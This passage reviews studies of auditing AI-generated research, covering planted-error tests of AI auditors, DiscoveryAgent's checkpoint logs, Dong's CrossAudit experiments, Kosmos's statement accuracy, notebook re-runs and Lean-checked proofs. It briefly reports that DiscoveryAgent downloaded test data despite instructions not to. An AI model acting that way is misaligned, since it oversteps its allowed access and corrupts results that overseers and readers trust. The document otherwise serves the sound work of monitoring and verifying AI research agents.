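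Luo and colleagues then built a set of 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand and edited the logs to match where necessary. An AI auditor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) judged each project from the paper alone, and again with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | F1, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | F1, with logs and code |
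|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 0.61 | 72.5% | 0.76 |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 0.46 | 80.0% | 0.81 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 0.45 | 73.5% | 0.74 |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 0.41 | 70.0% | 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% | 0.48 | 74.0% | 0.75 |

With only the paper, the auditor was about as accurate as a coin toss. Flagging every project would also have given 50% accuracy, with a higher F1 of 0.67. With the logs and code, the auditor caught 78.3% of the faults, up from 47.0%, and wrongly flagged 30.0% of sound projects, down from 44.3%. The gain was largest for data leakage, probably because the code shows directly how a system divided its data.

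A false alarm rate of 30% would still be a serious problem for a journal. If 10 of 100 submitted papers had one of these faults, the auditor would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 of the 90 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the logs from that of the code, because the auditor received them together.

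Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah again concluded, in the October 2026 journal version of *The more you automate, the less you see*, that audits are much more reliable with the full research record than with the manuscript alone. They want journals to require logs and code with AI-generated papers.

### Audits of DiscoveryAgent's records

A log also helps more when an auditor can easily find things in it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code in numbered checkpoints. A separate AI model, the audit agent, can search these checkpoints to answer questions or test claims.

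One test of audits covered three systems that had each built a classifier for variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos (a research system from the company Edison Scientific), and a general coding agent.

1. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report.
2. They had Claude models alter 25 of the 50, and repeated this with five different selections. The alterations included changing numbers or sample sizes, exaggerating effects, removing stated limitations, and describing checks that nobody had run.
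3. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 searched the system's records and labelled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as catching an alteration.

The strongest auditor scored an F1 of 96.5% on DiscoveryAgent's records. An auditor that caught 24 of the 25 altered claims and raised one false alarm would score 96%. Auditors scored lower on the other two systems' records, where weaker auditor models were further behind the strongest than they were on DiscoveryAgent's. With only the reports, the strongest auditor averaged 26.8% for DiscoveryAgent, 13.5% for Kosmos and 31.5% for the coding agent, which means it missed most of the alterations.

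The errors that auditors missed are more informative than the averages, because the evidence was in the records each time.

| System | Alteration | Auditors who caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | The rate of confusion between two rare kinds of star fell from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | Deep in a notebook's output, outside the main results table |
| Kosmos | The share of stars with data in one colour band rose from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In a file that the dataset summary only pointed to |
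| Coding agent | A warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate the model disappeared | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |
| Coding agent | Scores for rare kinds of star rose | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed results from different versions of the model |

DiscoveryAgent's developers designed and ran this test, so the comparison with other systems needs independent confirmation. The alterations also varied in difficulty across systems. AI graders rated the difficulty without knowing which system each claim came from, and DiscoveryAgent's records still gave better results when alterations with the same difficulty rating were compared.

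Having at least half of the claims wrong is probably unrealistic, as with the planted errors in Basu's test of NabaOS. The score also measures only whether a report agrees with its record.

The audit agents also helped find errors that nobody had planted. In a study of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data despite instructions not to, and an audit agent identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restarted from the checkpoint before that round with stricter controls. In a genetics study, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had wrongly treated all genes whose symbols began with "CD" as copies of one ancestral gene, which undermined the round's conclusion.

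### Human reviewers with and without an audit agent

Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people find errors. They planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper, leaving out the most obvious ones, and gave eight reviewers an hour each. Four had the paper and code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and an audit agent |
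|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, all four reviewers | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

According to the paper's summary, scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors (3.50 versus 0.25), where "valid" means that the error was one of the 36 planted ones. The paper also reports a ninefold difference in the share of reported problems that matched planted errors (42.4% versus 4.8%). This second comparison measures accuracy more than quantity.

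Both ratios depend on the single planted error that the first group found. If that group had found two, the ratio of 14 would have been 7. Reviewers with the audit agent still did much better, but on average they found fewer than one in ten of the planted errors.

The study also can't show how much of the improvement came from the record, because one group had both an AI assistant and the checkpoints and the other had neither. A third group with an AI assistant but only the paper and code would have helped separate the effect of the record from that of the assistant.

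Audit agents also make mistakes. In one session, the agent reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper. A reviewer who copied the agent's findings without checking them would have reported an error that did not exist.

### Errors that agree with the record

An audit that compares a report with its log can't detect an error that appears in both. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured this limit in three studies of scientific work. Dong preregistered the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the results.

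The studies used CrossAudit, a product that combines ordinary software checks with an AI auditor from a different company than the model that wrote the work. The auditor read each program eight times and each set of results or data four times. An item counted as flagged if the auditor found a problem serious enough to block it in any reading.

| What the auditor examined | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged |
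|---|---|---|
| Code, when the task described the whole problem | 87.7% of 81 | 68.7% of 150 |
| The same code, when the task described only the relevant step | 72.8% of 81 | 36.0% of 150 |
| Reported results, software checks | 49 of 74 | 0 of 74 |
| Reported results, AI auditor that also saw the software's findings | 72 of 74 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables, software checks | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Data tables, AI auditor | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

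The study of reported results is the most relevant to provenance, because its software checked whether every number in a report matched the source it cited. The software flagged all 49 faulty cases in which the report, results file and run log disagreed somewhere, but none of the 25 in which Dong had written the same wrong number into all three. If someone changed the school's lead reading from 12 to 2 in the laboratory's database before the agent queried it, the agent's report and log would also agree on the wrong number.

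The AI auditor flagged 23 of these 25 consistent errors, 21 of them for a sound reason. It usually worked out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. This worked because the programs were small enough to follow by hand. It would be little help with measurements, which can't be calculated from code.

When Dong read the auditor's objections to the 12 supposedly correct results, which had been counted as false alarms, eight identified real defects in how Dong had built the test, such as a wrong unit label. The other four were wrong. A false alarm rate can therefore partly reflect errors in the test itself, and a researcher can't tell how much without reading the objections.

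In the code study, many false alarms came from the wording of the task. Each program was meant to solve one step of a larger problem, but the auditor at first received a description of the whole problem and sometimes objected that the program didn't solve all of it. Describing only the step nearly halved the false alarms, but the auditor also caught fewer faulty programs.

The data study shows why both kinds of check are useful. The AI auditor detected that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. Dong had converted that one value to a different unit. But the auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which Dong had shuffled the results column. Together, the software and the auditor flagged 112 of the 140 faulty tables.

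The choice of auditor also matters. A second AI model, which had written the programs for the other studies, flagged 67 of the 140 correct tables. In at least 48 of those cases it had misread the file, for example by miscounting the rows.

Dong's studies used small files, and all the faults in the results and data were planted. AI models made every judgement that needed a rater, and no human checked them.

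### Kosmos's accuracy by kind of statement

Planted errors can show what auditors catch, but not how often an AI system's ordinary statements are wrong. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured that error rate for their own research system of the same name. Every statement in the system's reports cites either a paper or a notebook containing the analysis behind it, so each can be traced to its source.

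The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge each one by doing their own analysis or literature search. The scientists couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
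| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretations were much less reliable than the other statements, even though a reader could trace them just as easily. Mitchener and colleagues think this is because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The literature figure is slightly above the 40–80% range that the DeepTRACE audit found for citations by research agents, though the two studies measured different things.

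The figure for interpretations is rough because it rests on only 19 statements. Even if those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The evaluators also may not have been fully independent. The paper's summary describes them as independent scientists, but its contributions list credits several coauthors with evaluating Kosmos's output, including one who works at Edison Scientific.

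These results also suggest recording whether each claim labelled "inferred" came from a calculation or a judgement. Most of Kosmos's data analysis statements and all of its interpretations would probably get that label, although the two types of statement differed in accuracy by more than 27 percentage points.

### An independent test in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about how cells and patients respond to radiation. They reconstructed the analyses behind the hypotheses using the same public datasets, then checked whether the genes Kosmos had picked did better than genes picked at random.

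Suppose Kosmos says that the activity of five genes predicts how cells respond. The test has three steps.

1. Measure how closely the activity of those five genes tracks the response.
2. Do the same for 10,000 random sets of five genes.
3. Count how many random sets do at least as well.

If most of them do, the data give no reason to think that the chosen genes are special.

| Hypothesis | Result | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
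|---|---|---|---|
| The activity of five DNA repair genes predicts a cell's response to radiation | Correlation of −0.40 across four cell lines | 75.6% | False |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation turns one group of genes down | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation turns another group up | Correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
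| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment | Better than chance at ranking 248 patients by risk | 1.66% for ranking, 37.4% for size of effect | Uncertain |

(OGT and CDO1 were parts of the same hypothesis.)

"False" is too strong for the first hypothesis. With only four cell lines, the two rankings would be identical or exactly reversed by chance about 8% of the time, so the data could hardly have settled the question.

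"Well supported" may be too strong for CDO1. The test assumes that Kosmos chose the gene in advance, but Kosmos had analysed the same dataset. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well as CDO1, so a system that searched thousands of genes would almost certainly find a correlation this strong. A complete log would help by showing how many genes Kosmos tried before it reported CDO1, but a test on new cell lines would be better.

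Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their method treats genes as interchangeable, although genes often work in groups. Three hypotheses are also far too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right.

### Re-running the analysis

A reader who doubts a computed result can run the computation again if they have the code, the data and the right software versions. Published research often comes without these. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tried to re-run notebooks automatically on a large scale.

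| Stage | Notebooks remaining |
|---|---|
| Found through published articles | 27,271 |
| Written in the Python language | 22,578 |
| Listed the software they needed in a standard file | 15,817 |
| All the listed software could be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave results identical to the originals | 879 |

Of the notebooks whose software could be installed, 8.5% reproduced their original results. Nearly all the others stopped with an error, so their results were neither confirmed nor contradicted. Of the 1,203 that finished, 73% gave identical results.

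The other 324 finished with different results, which calls for an explanation but doesn't prove a mistake. The same code can give different results with different software versions, and some notebooks fetch data from sources that change.

A successful re-run also repeats any mistake in the code, such as wrongly skipping readings with missing units. Re-running would have caught most of Dong's consistent errors, because the wrong numbers were in the files, not the program. It missed four faults in that study because the true values were so close to zero that the changes fell within the permitted rounding error.

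Re-running is still valuable because it gives critics something definite to examine. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiology paper that came with a notebook. Other researchers used the notebook to reproduce the analysis, which eventually led to the paper's retraction.

AI agents could make re-running easier by saving the software environment with their results. Brueckner and colleagues report that in K-Dense's comparison of three research assistants, only K-Dense's own assistant usually supplied a command that would regenerate the results.

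Testing a claim on new data is harder than re-running the original analysis, but it provides stronger evidence. Kosmos proposed that certain neurons in ageing mice lose proteins that keep an "eat me" signal off the cell's surface, while the brain's immune cells become more active. Mitchener and colleagues tested this with their own data analysis agent. All five runs on the original data supported the claim, as did all five on another laboratory's mouse data and four of five on human data. A flaw in the original dataset could have affected all the runs on it. Such a flaw is less likely to explain the results from the other datasets, though the same company's agent did every analysis.

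### Computer-checked proofs

Readers can check some mathematical claims without knowing their history. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

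A Lean file states a theorem precisely and gives a proof in small steps. A fairly short program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. For example, if the file has already proved that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, the kernel accepts that 12 is even. If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects it, even if the explanation beside it is convincing.

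Anyone with the file and enough computing power can repeat this check. They don't need Claude's prompts, its failed attempts or any assurance about its honesty, because a lucky guess that passes is as valid as a proof a mathematician planned for years. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the file contains no unwarranted assumptions. They can do both by examining the file, regardless of who or what wrote it.

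The claim that the school's water had 12 micrograms of lead per litre is different because it depends on an event. Someone filled a bottle at a tap on 3 March, and a machine measured the lead in it. Readers can't check that event from the text alone, so they need a record of it and some reason to trust the record. A computer could prove that 12 is above a legal limit of 10, but not that the laboratory tested the right bottle.

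Many scientific claims combine observations with calculations. If a school's AI agent averages 40 recorded readings, software can check the calculation completely, so only the readings need provenance. Auditors therefore have fewer claims to trace when an AI system runs its calculations in programs that can be checked.

### Whether readers use labels of origin

None of these experiments tested whether readers act on the labels "observed", "inferred", "simulated", "reported" and "merely plausible". Queen and colleagues came closest by giving reviewers an audit agent, but the reviewers had to ask it questions and did not see a label beside each claim.

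Kosmos's results give a rough idea of how much such labels could help. The evaluators rejected 21 of the 102 statements, including eight of the 19 interpretations. With accurate labels, a reader with time to check only 19 statements could check the interpretations and find eight errors, compared with about four if they chose statements at random.

That calculation assumes that readers notice the labels, understand them and change what they check. They might instead trust every labelled sentence, or stop reading the labels after the first page. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same AI-written report, with labels in only one version, and counting the errors each group finds and the correct claims it wrongly rejects. The test should include some wrong labels, because a reader who trusts a false "observed" label could do worse than one who has no labels.
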